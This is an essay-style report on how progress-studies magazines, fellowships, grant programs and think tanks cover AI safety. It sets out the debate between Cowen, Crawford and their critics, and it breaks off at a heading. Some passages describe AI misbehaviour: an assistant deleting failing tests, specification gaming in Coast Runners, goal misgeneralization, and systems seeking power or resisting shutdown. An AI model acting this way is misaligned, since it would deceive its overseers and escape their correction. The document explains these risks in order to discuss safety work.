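# How Progress-Movement Magazines, Fellowships and Grant Programs Treat AI

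## The progress movement and the institutions it built

The progress movement is a loose network of writers, institutes and funders who study why science, technology and economies advance, and who want them to advance further. Its intellectual side is called progress studies. Since 2018, people in or near the network have started a magazine, a book publisher, a writing fellowship, a grant program and a Washington think tank. All of these now deal with artificial intelligence (AI). Observers disagree about whether they give real attention to AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, or mostly present AI as a way to produce more wealth, health, energy and knowledge. The second approach can be called abundance framing.

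### From an essay to a movement

The movement's name dates from July 2019, when The Atlantic ran an essay by Patrick Collison, co-founder and chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. Cowen introduced the essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *We need a new science of progress* (2019). They used "progress" to mean the mix of economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organizational advancement that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They argued that no broad intellectual movement existed to understand how this happens, let alone to speed it up.

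They complained that the relevant work is scattered, not that scholars ignore the subject. Someone who wants to know how to find and train the most talented students must read psychometricians on tests, sociologists on networks, economists on the backgrounds of inventors, and sports statisticians on what predicts athletic success. These researchers do not necessarily attend the same conferences or publish in the same journals.

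The new field was also meant to be practical. It would study successful people, institutions and cultures and then "concoct policies and prescriptions" for more of the same, as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019). Collison and Cowen likened the field to medicine rather than biology. Psychology of Technology Institute's *On Progress* treats that comparison as the essay's real novelty, because the openly normative aim was new even though the subject matter was not.

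Many academics disliked the essay. The economist Diane Coyle (2019) described a wave of indignation among scholars who pointed to the large literature that already existed. Lady Science's *Progress Studies and other Merry-Go-Rounds* was ruder and reduced the essay to the claim that a society which studies progress will have more progress. Cowen answered on Marginal Revolution that the essay discusses its antecedents in at least nine paragraphs. He has a point, but the dispute over who studied progress first does not address the essay's medical ambition. That ambition makes AI awkward for the movement, because people who set out to accelerate technology must eventually decide what to do about a technology that many of its builders consider dangerous.

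Responses came quickly, and Collison kept a list of them on his website. It included a new online magazine, a newsletter on progress studies by the economist Matt Clancy and a Slack community. By 2024 the Roots of Progress Institute was able to list many related labels, from the "abundance agenda" to "American dynamism". The movement has little to do with progressives in the American political sense, as Reason, a libertarian magazine, explains. The institute held the movement's first annual conference that year. Over 350 people came to the second, and the institute planned for about 400 at the third, in Berkeley in October 2026, with AI and robotics as one of three tracks.

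### What AI safety means

An AI system can do serious harm in several ways. It may pursue a goal that its makers did not intend. For example, a programming assistant told to make every test pass may delete the tests that fail. Alignment is the task of making a system pursue the goals its developers or users actually have. Even a perfectly obedient system is dangerous if a malicious person controls it. People may also hand over so much important work to AI systems that they can no longer correct the systems or switch them off. AI safety covers technical work on all of these problems and the governance meant to prevent them, such as laws on testing or agreements between states.

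Much of the concern about such dangers developed in a neighboring movement, effective altruism, which tries to find where money and effort do the most good. Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue* describes how effective altruists began by asking which charity saves the most lives per dollar, extended their concern to people who do not exist yet, and concluded that preventing human extinction was the most important cause. The article calls this top-down thinking and contrasts it with a more bottom-up progress community. If that is right, the progress movement's founding idea is compatible with AI safety but does not lead directly to it.

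Collison takes AI seriously but has not made it his main cause. Around the start of 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Patrick Collison*, that everyone ought to be "highly perplexed" about AI. He said he knew of no law of physics that would prevent a language model from helping anybody make and spread smallpox, and he was not sure the world would be fine if such a model circulated widely. When Patel asked why biologists should not work on reducing risks first, Collison replied that this might not change their work very much, because defending against engineered diseases requires the same basic capabilities as curing existing ones.

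This idea is typical of the progress movement, and it is reasonable in biology, where a better understanding of cells helps against any pathogen. It applies less easily to alignment, because making an AI system more capable does not by itself make it more controllable.

### The five institutions

Four writers started Works in Progress in 2020 as an online magazine of "new and underrated ideas to improve the world", and it is now part of Stripe. Its most-read articles are about topics such as housing shortages, the beauty of concrete and the quality of Japanese railways. The list of interests on the Works in Progress website runs from economic growth to aesthetics and does not name AI, though it does include "technology", which could cover AI.

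Stripe Press, the payments company's book publisher, is older than the Atlantic essay. Axios' *Payments company Stripe is getting into book publishing* (2018) reported its first title, a handbook for fast-growing companies by the investor Elad Gil, and a forthcoming one by Cowen. Stripe then talked mainly about helping entrepreneurs. It has also described the press's purpose more broadly, as publishing books on technological, economic and scientific advancement that inspire optimistic thinking about the future.

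The Roots of Progress Institute grew out of a blog by Jason Crawford, who is still its president. According to its *About* page, it exists to establish "a new philosophy of progress for the 21st century", and it pursues this through a fellowship for writers, the annual conference and an online forum. It wants its fellows to become independent authors with their own readers, so it does not publish them under a house name.

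Emergent Ventures is a grant program at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. The Mercatus Center (2018) launched it with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation. Cowen runs it on the principle, which he set out at the time, that a proposal should face only a single layer of "no". He explains in *Philanthropy “Pop-Ups,” Risk-Taking, and the Value of Small Bets* that large foundations send each proposal past many people who can veto it and who gain little by backing anything strange. The cost of processing proposals this way makes small grants hardly worthwhile. Cowen argues that one evaluator with the final word can make small, unusual grants cheaply, though he expected most of them to fail. By September 2026 the program had reached its 59th cohort, or group of winners announced together (Marginal Revolution, *Emergent Ventures winners, 59th cohort*, 2026).

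The Institute for Progress, a think tank founded by Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney, is the only one of the five that wrote a concern for safety into its founding mission. Its *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022) promised to accelerate scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future", and named both progress studies and effective altruism as movements the institute admired. The institute was then worried mainly about pandemics, and its first three areas of work were the organization of science, immigration and biosecurity. The paper mentioned AI once, as a tool that was revealing the secrets of molecules.

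The Institute for Progress's *Team* page lists emerging technology among five policy areas. In August 2026 the institute published 23 recommendations on how the United States should prepare for AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves. Two months later it published a plan to double America's AI lead over China by the end of 2027. The institute evidently holds both concerns at once, which is a reason not to judge any of these institutions by a single publication.

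The five are also not independent sources. Collison and Cowen both advise the Roots of Progress Institute, for example, and the editor in chief of Works in Progress sits on the Mercatus Center's board.

### What would count as a real place

Much of the disagreement about these institutions comes from people meaning different things by "a real place." Four tests make the phrase more definite.

The simplest measure is the share of an institution's articles, books or grants that have AI safety as their main subject, but the result depends on the denominator. If a magazine has published 200 articles, of which 20 concern AI and 4 of those concern AI safety, then safety makes up 2 percent of its articles and 20 percent of its AI coverage. Both figures are correct, though a critic will quote the lower one and the editor the higher. The first measures how much priority the magazine gives safety among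 all its subjects, and the second how prominent safety is in its treatment of AI.

The prominence of safety material depends on where it appears. A cover essay or conference keynote reaches more people and signals more commitment than a link in a newsletter. Titles can be misleading. The Roots of Progress Institute gave its 2026 conference tracks on "AI & Robotics" and "Security & Resilience", and a talk on AI safety could be in either or neither.

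The fellowship and the grant program mostly back people, so their choice of people reveals more about how they treat AI than any count of texts. In 2024, Roots of Progress Institute's *The Roots of Progress Fellowship* offered a track for writers on AI, with three to five places, and asked among other things for work on risk and safety that steers "between complacency and doomerism". That invitation is evidence of interest, but the names of the fellows are better evidence. The winners at Emergent Ventures reflect Cowen's own judgment to an unusual degree, but they also reflect who applies. Cowen cannot fund a safety project that nobody sends him, and safety researchers may well go first to funders who specialize in their field.

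Another test is whether fellows went on to write about AI safety, or grant winners to found something in it. This test matters most but is the hardest to apply, since a person who was already heading into AI safety would probably have got there anyway. The institutions' own figures are little help. Nineteen writers completed the first fellowship in 2023, and the Roots of Progress Institute reports that 80 percent of fellows strongly agreed that it had significantly accelerated their careers. These are the fellows' own assessments, and they don't show what the careers are about. Cowen's approach makes the test even harder to apply. If he expects most grants to fail and a few to matter enormously, then one winner who changes AI safety could be worth more than fifty who never touch it, and a simple count would not reflect that.

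### Sorting articles, fellows and grants

To apply the first three tests one has to sort items that concern AI, and four categories are enough.

| Category | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Safety-centred | An article, fellow or grant whose main subject is AI safety |
| Risk-adjacent | A subject that touches AI risk without centring on it, such as AI politics, chip security or the moral status of AI systems |
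| AI use or industry | AI as a tool, product, business or research technique, with no main concern for its dangers |
| Unclear | An AI item with too brief a description to classify |

The top two rows, safety-centred and risk-adjacent, are the hardest to tell apart. For example, an invented essay, "The Honest Chip", proposes hardware that would let inspectors check what a data center is training. It opens with the claim that governments will need such chips to enforce a ban on AI systems that nobody can control. The other four-fifths covers smuggling routes, circuit design and costs to manufacturers. The essay is safety-centred if judged by its opening, because AI safety includes governance meant to prevent loss of control, but risk-adjacent if judged by its bulk, which is about chip security.

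One test is whether the essay would still have a point if the danger went away. Smuggling would still be a problem for export law, so "risk-adjacent" seems the better label. But another reader could fairly reply that nobody would want the inspectors without the ban. The choice of label matters in a small sample. If a magazine has run ten articles on AI and only one other is clearly about safety, counting this essay as safety raises the safety share from 10 percent to 20.

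Grant lists pose a different problem because their descriptions are often only a few words long. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 56th cohort* (2026) describes one winner's project only as "AI evaluations". An evaluation tests what an AI system does, and it might measure whether a model will help someone build a weapon or whether it answers customers' emails politely. The project is therefore best classified as "unclear", and a list with many such entries supports only a minimum figure for safety work.

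Some relevant work fits none of the categories and so isn't counted, such as a grant for virus detection with no stated link to AI. If Collison is right about biology, a program to detect new viruses would also reduce the damage from a virus that terrorists designed with an AI system's help.

Finally, a share means little without a comparison. Works in Progress lists ten fields of interest and "much more", so an equal split would give each field less than a tenth of the magazine, and AI safety is only part of a field. If 3 percent of its articles centred on safety, that would look like neglect to someone who thinks AI might end human civilization. But if general magazines of ideas gave the subject half a percent, 3 percent would be six times the usual attention.

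## Three views of how these institutions treat AI

People in and around the progress movement disagree about how likely an AI disaster is, and therefore about how much attention magazines and grant programs should give AI safety. Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the long-run dangers of AI well enough to plan for them, so people should build the technology and adapt to it. Jason Crawford thinks making AI safe is a form of progress, and that the movement can take on this work without changing its character. Their critics think AI may be fundamentally different from earlier inventions, and that optimism learned from those inventions leads the movement to treat safety as a minor concern.

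### Build and adapt

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) writes that most living Americans have known only a world in which their country dominates and technology changes slowly. He thinks AI is ending this period of slow change and that nobody can say what will follow, just as no one at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what they would bring. So he declines to argue over the details when people predict that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human, will probably destroy humanity. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including this one, is pretty unlikely.

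He also offers an explanation for why clever people become pessimistic about the future. He thinks it is easier to describe destruction than to describe how a complicated society will hold together, so the future looks worse the longer someone reasons about it from a blank slate. He doesn't think people can choose to keep things as they are, because the quiet period is ending with or without AI. They can only try to benefit from the change. He expects AI to bring cheaper intelligence, help against other threats to human survival, and a somewhat longer American lead over China.

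He still wants people to do constructive work on alignment, "just as we do with all other technologies", and says he has funded some through Emergent Ventures. An editor or funder who agreed with him would probably publish a lot on what AI can do and how to adjust to it, pay for some technical safety work, and publish little on how the world might end.

According to the summary of his EconTalk interview that Cowen (2023) posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also thinks people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of a risk that is far from certain. He told the magazine The Point that he had never been convinced AI would destroy the world or turn people into paper clips, according to The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*.

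In an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, recorded at the Roots of Progress conference in 2024, Cowen explained why he doubts that AI will drive explosive growth. He has adapted his own work to AI, saying that he now writes for AIs instead of humans. In February 2026 OpenAI made several announcements, among them that GPT-5 and an automated laboratory had together cut the cost of producing proteins by 40 percent. Cowen commented that this would go down as "some kind of turning point" (quoted in Crawford 2026, *Links and short notes, 2026-02-20*).

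Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes AI risk seriously, thinks Cowen draws the wrong conclusion from uncertainty. His reply, Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, is named after the supposed error of treating something as safe because nobody knows what it will do. Alexander puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or its prospects, at 33 percent. He therefore expects that things will probably turn out well and Cowen will tease him for having worried. That outcome wouldn't prove him wrong, since a one-in-three danger usually doesn't happen.

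Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), answers Cowen line by line in *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He asks what counts as a "specific scenario" and says his own fear needs very little detail. He argues that if people build something smarter and faster than themselves that can copy itself, and somebody gives it a goal, by default it will end up controlling the future. He compares this to a forecast someone might have made after the discovery of fire, that humans would multiply, dominate the earth and destroy much of what other animals value. Nobody could have foreseen the details, but the broad forecast would have been right.

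Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answers that everyone will face radical uncertainty anyway. Mowshowitz replies that if everyone must board some plane eventually, he would start working on airplane safety.

The critics have the stronger logical argument. Not knowing the future is no reason to expect good outcomes over bad ones, and Cowen is not consistently agnostic, since he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, makes a similar point in an exchange with Crawford in the magazine. She argues that anyone who thinks the future is too uncertain to assign probabilities must also say that nobody can tell whether AI will transform everything soon or leave centuries of business as usual. She rejects that conclusion because the main worries come from observing existing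 systems.

But Mowshowitz's argument also has a gap, at the words "by default". Someone who accepts that a very capable system could take control may still doubt that it would try. One reader of his later essay *The Dial of Progress* (2023) objected that the AI systems people are likely to build have little incentive to learn to seek power as a means to other goals. If so, the general forecast does depend on a detail, namely how developers train the systems.

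Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts that AI will go ahead but wants far more safety work than Cowen does. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he recalls that during Covid one loud camp wanted permanent lockdown and another wanted to let the virus spread unchecked, while a few well-placed people pushed for vaccines at maximum speed. He wants an "Operation Warp Speed" for alignment, named after the American government's crash vaccine program. Support for alignment research can therefore mean a few grants or a national emergency effort, depending on who is speaking.

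### Safety as part of progress

Crawford wrote his fullest statement, The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, for readers tempted to side with the techno-optimists and spend their energy attacking predictions of doom. He asks them to think of safety as something progress has achieved, like wealth. The first cars had no seat belts or even turn signals, and many X-ray technicians had hands amputated because they worked without shielding. Engineers solved these problems, but only after people had been hurt. Over the twentieth century the public came to demand testing beforehand. Crawford considers this demand rational because a new technology has to start from a higher standard when daily life is already safe.

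Crawford knows why his readers distrust talk of safety. Concern for safety has stunted nuclear power and delayed lifesaving treatments, and it is the first objection opponents raise to any new technology. In 1820s Britain, before any passenger locomotive service existed, one commentator hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. Crawford still concludes that the culture of safety should be reformed rather than abolished. He also argues that people are already worried about AI, and that if technologists offer no plan that lets development continue, the public will adopt someone else's.

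Crawford's *Four lenses on AI risks*, published by The Roots of Progress, compares AI to four things: buggy software, a complex system such as a financial market that can collapse without warning, an employee who games the bonus scheme, and an advanced civilization or species arriving among weaker ones. In the last comparison, the worst outcome is human extinction. Crawford wrote then that autonomous AI agents did not yet exist but inevitably would. In February 2026, he apologized for a late newsletter and explained that he had been busy programming with such agents.

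In Asterisk, he calls for thorough testing of models before release, monitoring afterwards, advance plans for more capable systems, and better defenses against pandemics and cyberattacks, whatever their cause. But he opposes licenses for chips or training runs, and new agencies that must approve AI systems before release. He favors the approach of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body sponsored by fire insurers, and sees METR, which evaluates AI models, as something like its successor.

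In a Progress Forum exchange collected in *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*, James Babcock asked about a sudden leap in AI capability. Crawford replied that AI safety is a real issue but mostly a job for the technologists and founders who build and deploy the systems. He considered the leap too hard to reason about without a lot of speculation, a view that seems similar to Cowen's.

Michael Nielsen (2024), a scientist at the Astera Institute, gives the best reason to doubt that builders will do enough. He argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that markets supply safety well when customers can see the danger quickly. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet, and three crashed in its first year. Customers turned away, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer planes. Early refrigerators leaked ammonia and killed people, so manufacturers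 switched to CFCs, which were safe in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer. It took decades to understand that damage and an international treaty to stop it. An AI company's customers will notice if a chatbot insults them, but they have no comparable way to notice a slowly rising chance of catastrophe.

Crawford's history fits Nielsen's argument well. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, a chapter of his *Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, he describes how the insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories were losing money on burned buildings, which gave them a direct motive to pay for tests. Nobody had a similar motive to reduce smog. The engineer Eugene Houdry demonstrated a catalytic device for cleaning exhaust in 1954, but converters became standard in new cars only around 1975, after clean air laws had forced manufacturers to cut emissions. Crawford acknowledges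 this and says that some solutions come from law, education or culture.

His position has a tension, since he approves of health inspections before restaurants open but disapproves of official approval before AI models are released. He could fairly answer that inspectors know what a clean kitchen looks like, while nobody can yet say what would prove an AI system safe. Collier thinks competent regulators can help an industry, citing aviation as an example.

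*The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* (Crawford, 2025) is mixed evidence for the claim that the movement already treats safety as part of progress. Crawford published it chapter by chapter and announced a revised edition from MIT Press. He lists "rogue AI" among the harms of progress, beside pollution and radiation, and insists that there is no tradeoff between progress and safety. But the detailed stories of safety work in that chapter are about electrical fires, drug testing and smog. The section devoted to AI, *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, is mainly about how people in the "intelligence age" will be able to do anything they want. A reader would come away with a sound general attitude to risk and a rather vivid picture of AI's benefits.

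### A technology that may differ in kind

The critics' first charge is that people let their feelings about technology take the place of a forecast. In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (2025), Kelsey Piper, who writes for the magazine The Argument, describes a forecast with three lines for American income per person. One rises about tenfold by 2034, one falls to zero because humans are extinct, and one continues the existing trend. Piper calls this almost comically unhelpful but more honest than most analysis. Some people who hate AI conclude that it won't matter, while others who like technology conclude that AI will enrich everyone smoothly, as the internet did.

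This describes Cowen poorly, since he expects panic and great upheavals in people's fortunes. It is a better warning for editors of magazines about successful inventions. A writer who has spent years on vaccines, railways and cheap energy has learned, correctly, that frightened people often block useful things, but that lesson may not apply to AI.

Nielsen argues that it might not, because he worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he believes that artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would hasten their discovery, and that alignment alone would not remove the danger.

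Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, uses the example of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, so the model performs very badly when asked to produce such viruses. But they also released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that further training could undo the precaution. Companies have a good reason to do that training, because gene therapy needs viruses that enter human cells and evade the immune system.

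Patrick Collison argues that in biology the same knowledge both cures diseases and defends against engineered ones. Nielsen agrees, but denies that defenses keep pace with threats automatically. A new threat can appear as soon as someone discovers it, while defenses often have to wait for whole societies to coordinate. He too uses fire as a comparison. Rather than trying to make matches safe, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year as of 2014 on better materials, building codes and ways to detect and respond to fires.

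He thinks optimists make the future, and he is not asking anyone to give up on technology. He distinguishes wise optimists, who study the dangers in order to overcome them, from foolish ones, whom he likens to a cancer patient who "chooses optimism" and ignores the diagnosis. He told an audience at his employer, whose motto is "The future, faster", that "which future?" is a good question to ask.

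Nielsen admits that he can't describe a convincing route to disaster, partly because any route a human can describe doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. He also thinks that belief in recipes for ruin depends a lot on a person's training, and that many economists lack a physicist's intuition for what nature may contain. Cowen would presumably respond that an argument that rests on intuition and can't be spelled out is a reason to stay agnostic.

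Crawford's objection is more practical. Nielsen wants society to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach called differential technological development. Crawford agrees that this is possible but asks how anyone knows in advance which technologies are which. He complains that he hears far more general advocacy of the idea than analysis of particular fields, and says that without this analysis it becomes a call to slow everything down.

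Mowshowitz's theory is more pointed because it concerns motive. In *The Dial of Progress* he suggests that Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen believe public debate can't handle nuance. On this reading, they think society in effect has one dial for housing, energy and AI alike, which turns toward either more permission or more restriction. Any talk of extinction, however careful, turns it toward restriction. The sensible course is then to praise progress in public while quietly helping with safety, and Mowshowitz grants that Cowen has supported private technical work.

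Mowshowitz half agrees with this picture and says he would turn the dial up himself. But he argues that people who care about details can still win better policies. During Covid, some of them got saner rules on masks and outdoor gatherings.

The theory is guesswork about what Cowen privately thinks, and although it would explain a lot, his published reasons are enough to explain his behavior. It also fails for Crawford, who says that "there is not a single dial of progress" and has publicly urged his own side to take the risks seriously. Nielsen's foolish optimists are "accels", who want to accelerate superintelligence and deny or minimize the danger. He says some of them celebrated when OpenAI's safety team fell apart in 2024. A magazine that merely prefers to write about railways is very different from these people, so the charge against the progress institutions needs evidence from what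 they have published and funded.

### What each view predicts

These writers were arguing about AI and not about article counts, so their predictions have to be inferred from their positions.

| | Cowen's view | Crawford's view | The critics' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and books | Mostly AI use or industry, with few disaster scenarios | Safety appears regularly, often inside pieces about benefits | Safety-centred work is rare and doesn't grow as AI becomes more capable |
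| Fellows and grants | Some technical alignment work, from people who impressed the funder | People working on safety appear in most cohorts | A few exceptions, which defenders mention often |
| What would count against it | No alignment grants at all | Safety appears only as a principle or a historical analogy | Frequent and prominent work on safety |

Cowen and the critics expect much the same numbers. If a magazine publishes thirty pieces on AI and two center on safety, Cowen could call that sensible while the critics call it neglect. Counting articles can show that Crawford is too generous to the movement, but not whether Cowen or the critics are right.

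A gap between grants and essays would also be ambiguous. Mowshowitz's theory predicts more safety work in the grant lists, where few people look, than in the magazines. But Cowen's stated preference for technical alignment work over speculative arguments about doom could produce the same gap. Change over time is more informative. AI became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, so if Crawford is right, attention to safety should have grown along with attention to AI.

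### Where the three sides part

Alexander, who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in three, and Cowen, who sees it as one distant possibility among many, would naturally disagree about how much coverage is enough. The answer also depends on what other outlets already cover. Crawford says the movement favors technologies that seem overlooked or underrated, and by mid-2023 the New York Times, the BBC and Time were all reporting on the fear that AI might kill everyone. An editor could reasonably decide that the subject didn't need another magazine. But newspapers were mostly covering the alarm, and Crawford also remarks in his plea for solutionism that the biggest risks and most important safety measures are among the least discussed. That seems like a good reason for this kind of magazine to cover them.

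Nielsen, the movement's sternest critic in this report, doesn't think that writing about AI's benefits counts against safety. The single-dial theory implies that it does, because enthusiasm pushes the dial and caution pulls it back. Nielsen welcomes optimistic essays about AI from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, while noting that they are not disinterested, because he thinks people can't understand the dangers well without a strong sense of what they stand to gain. Few critics would object to an enthusiastic article on AI-designed viruses for gene therapy if it explained the treatment and then spent a page on what else the same tools could make. Without that page, the article would omit part of its subject. So a critic should look at whether articles about benefits mention the relevant danger, as well as how many there are.

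Funding raises the question of whether backing a person counts as backing a cause. In Asterisk, Crawford contrasts effective altruists, who estimate a project's value on a spreadsheet, with progress funders, who look for brilliant people with crazy ideas. If a progress funder gives a nineteen-year-old money to build a telescope, and four years later she starts an alignment laboratory, the funder might count the laboratory as a success of its method. A critic would say that the funder backed talent and that the benefit to AI safety was luck. The critic seems right about what the funder meant to support, for which the fairest evidence is the project description at the time of the grant. But the telescope grant might still have done more for AI safety than several grants with "alignment" in the title.

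The last disagreement is about whether owners shape content, and it is the one where suspicion most easily goes beyond the evidence. Nielsen writes that some companies have begun to sow doubt about the dangers of superintelligence out of self-interest, as others did about climate change. One reader of *The Dial of Progress* suggested that Andreessen takes public positions that will attract startups and investors to his firm. Crawford warns that self-interest can also lead companies to join people who sincerely fear a technology, in a "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition, because the companies want to keep out competitors. None of this shows that an owner has changed the content of any progress magazine or book. A shortage of articles on AI safety could come from an owner's pressure, but it could also come from an editor who honestly agrees with Cowen or who receives no good drafts on the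 subject. Distinguishing between these explanations would require more specific evidence, such as a change in coverage after a change of owner, or an editor's account of why a piece never ran.

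## AI in Works in Progress magazine

Works in Progress has published very little about AI. From its founding in 2020 to late 2026, it ran at least two articles mainly on the subject. Séb Krier's "AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT" (2022) introduced readers to AI safety within two weeks of ChatGPT's release. Deena Mousa's "The algorithm will see you now" (September 2025), which the newsletter Understanding AI reprinted as "AI isn't replacing radiologists", explained why hospitals still want more radiologists. The magazine has published little about AI safety, but also little that expresses enthusiasm for AI.

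### How much the magazine publishes on AI

As a rough measure, six issues from different years (*Issue 01*, *Issue 08*, *Issue 10*, *Issue 18*, *Issue 20* and *Issue 25*) list 49 articles in total, and only Mousa's is mainly about AI.

| Issue | Articles | Mainly about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 18 | 7 | 0 |
| 20 | 9 | 1 |
| 25 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 1 |

The sample leaves out Krier's issue and may leave out other AI articles, so the count of two is a minimum. Heavy coverage is still unlikely, because if a tenth of the magazine's articles were about AI, a random sample of 49 would include one or none only about 4 percent of the time. At roughly eight articles an issue, 25 issues contain about 200 articles. Two AI articles would be 1 percent of that total, and the sample's rate of one in 49 would mean about four.

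Mousa's article belongs under AI use or industry, since she asks why hospitals use AI less than people expected. Krier's is safety-centred, though it is harder to place because about half of it describes advances in AI. That half would still work as a survey of the field if AI posed no danger, but there would be no reason to include the other half, which covers why AI systems pursue the wrong goals and who is trying to prevent it. The subtitle is also a call to take the risks seriously.

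Safety therefore makes up half of the known AI articles and about half a percent of all articles. The first figure means almost nothing because there are only two known AI articles. One more on another topic, such as AI in factories, would cut it to a third.

The magazine did not noticeably turn to AI in 2026. Its newsletter's *Sitemap* (2026) lists 28 items from January to early April, on subjects such as bus stops, statins and Roman inflation. The only one about AI is an audio version of Mousa's article, *The algorithm will see you now, Out Loud*. Four short pieces on the magazine's *Notes* page in June covered recessions, the architecture of Washington, democracy and a disease-causing protein. The closest article to AI in Issue 25 is "A cop's case for Flock", in which Ned Donovan defends police surveillance technology by arguing that more precise policing is less intrusive. None of these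 lists includes an article mainly about data centers, robots or self-driving cars.

### Krier's introduction to AI safety

Krier starts from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea that advanced AI might do terrible harm. The idea seemed far-fetched when most AI was weak, but Krier argues that AI has since improved enough to make it credible. In 2012, programs played the board game Go like strong amateurs, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world champion. In 2022, Meta's Cicero negotiated with people in plain English in Diplomacy, a game in which players need allies and sometimes betray them. Krier says that a year earlier many people would have laughed at the idea of an AI system deceiving a human.

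He then explains how a system could do harm without malice. In specification gaming, a system meets its objective as written but misses the purpose. OpenAI researchers trained an agent on Coast Runners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets on the way to the finish. The agent found targets that reappeared after each hit and circled endlessly, timing its loop to hit them again. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but it outscored human players. The agent had learned to score points well, but points were a poor measure of racing.

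A dolphin named Kelly did something similar when her handlers gave her fish for bringing them trash. She hid trash in a corner of her pool and tore off small pieces to exchange one at a time. Krier's grimmer example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines an AI system that reverses ocean acidification with a chemical reaction that also uses up most of the oxygen in the air.

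A system given the right objective can still learn the wrong goal if both goals call for the same behavior in training, which is called goal misgeneralization. Krier describes an agent that is rewarded for opening chests, each of which takes one key. In training, chests always outnumber keys, so an agent that cares about opening chests picks up every key, and its designers can't tell it apart from one that has come to value keys for their own sake. The difference appears when keys outnumber chests. With ten keys and three chests, an agent that values keys keeps collecting them after it has the three it needs, and leaves some chests shut.

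Tests would catch this only if somebody thought to change the ratio of keys to chests. A self-driving car might have a similar hidden weakness if it learned to drive in one state and then met slightly different road markings in another. People would barely notice the change, so nobody would think to test for it.

Power-seeking is the most disputed of the dangers Krier describes. A traffic system told to reduce congestion might try to take control of the cars. Krier cites research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a reward. The research found that in some settings such a system does best by keeping many options open. Switching it off would leave it with no options, so it has a reason to resist shutdown whatever its goal.

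Mowshowitz assumed that a very capable system would try to take control. Krier's evidence partly supports that assumption, but he acknowledges that it holds only under certain conditions, and he has no example of a system in ordinary use that behaves this way.

Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people interrupt and correct it. One proposal is to keep the system uncertain about what people want. Suppose it believes its plan has an 80 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 20 percent chance of losing 20. Going ahead regardless is worth 4 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). If the system leaves the off switch to an owner who can recognize a bad plan, the owner cancels the bad one and the average rises to 8, so the system does better by staying correctable. But it gains nothing if it is certain the plan is good, and it may do worse if it thinks its owner is a poor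 judge. The proposal is therefore weakest when a system is very confident, perhaps wrongly.

Krier also describes three research groups' work on these problems. Redwood Research trained a language model on fan fiction. Much of it was about the teenage spy Alex Rider, because the collection was so large that the team got only halfway through the letter A. The researchers tried to trick the model into calling violent passages nonviolent and used its mistakes as new training examples. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on more abstract questions, such as whether an agent could reason as if it might be flawed and so accept correction. The Alignment Research Center looked for ways to give existing models an incentive to tell the truth instead of producing whatever text seemed likely.

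Krier says that this work lacked an overall plan for dealing with the largest risks and that few proposals were clear. He contrasts the small field with food safety, in which more than 70,000 people take qualifications each year in the United Kingdom alone.

Krier cited several forecasts of advanced AI. In a 2017 survey, about a quarter of experts expected AGI within 20 years and another quarter thought it would take at least a hundred. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040. Another estimate, based on when computers would match the computing power of the brain, had moved from 2055 to 2040. When he wrote, GPT-3 was the latest model in its series, and Krier called all existing systems narrow. He also noted that fully self-driving cars had failed to arrive after more than a decade of promises. *Why Europe doesn’t have a Tesla*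 (2026), the magazine's February article about labor law, mentioned in passing that Waymo's robotaxis served six American cities.

Krier ends by arguing that safety and progress need not conflict much. He writes that very little AI safety work involves slowing anything down, and he hopes it will resemble seat belts and aircraft checks more than the rules that held back nuclear power. This is close to Crawford's position and was a fair description of the research Krier had just surveyed. A better method for finding a model's mistakes, for example, costs its developer little and may improve the product.

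But Krier's conclusion is harder to accept given his own warning, in the section on competition, that companies and governments may take excessive risks because whoever builds AGI first could gain an enormous advantage. A company in such a race risks falling behind if it spends even one extra month on testing. Requiring licenses for chips or official approval before release, which Crawford opposes, would conflict even more with moving quickly. Krier is probably right about technical research but too hopeful about rules.

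### Mousa on radiologists

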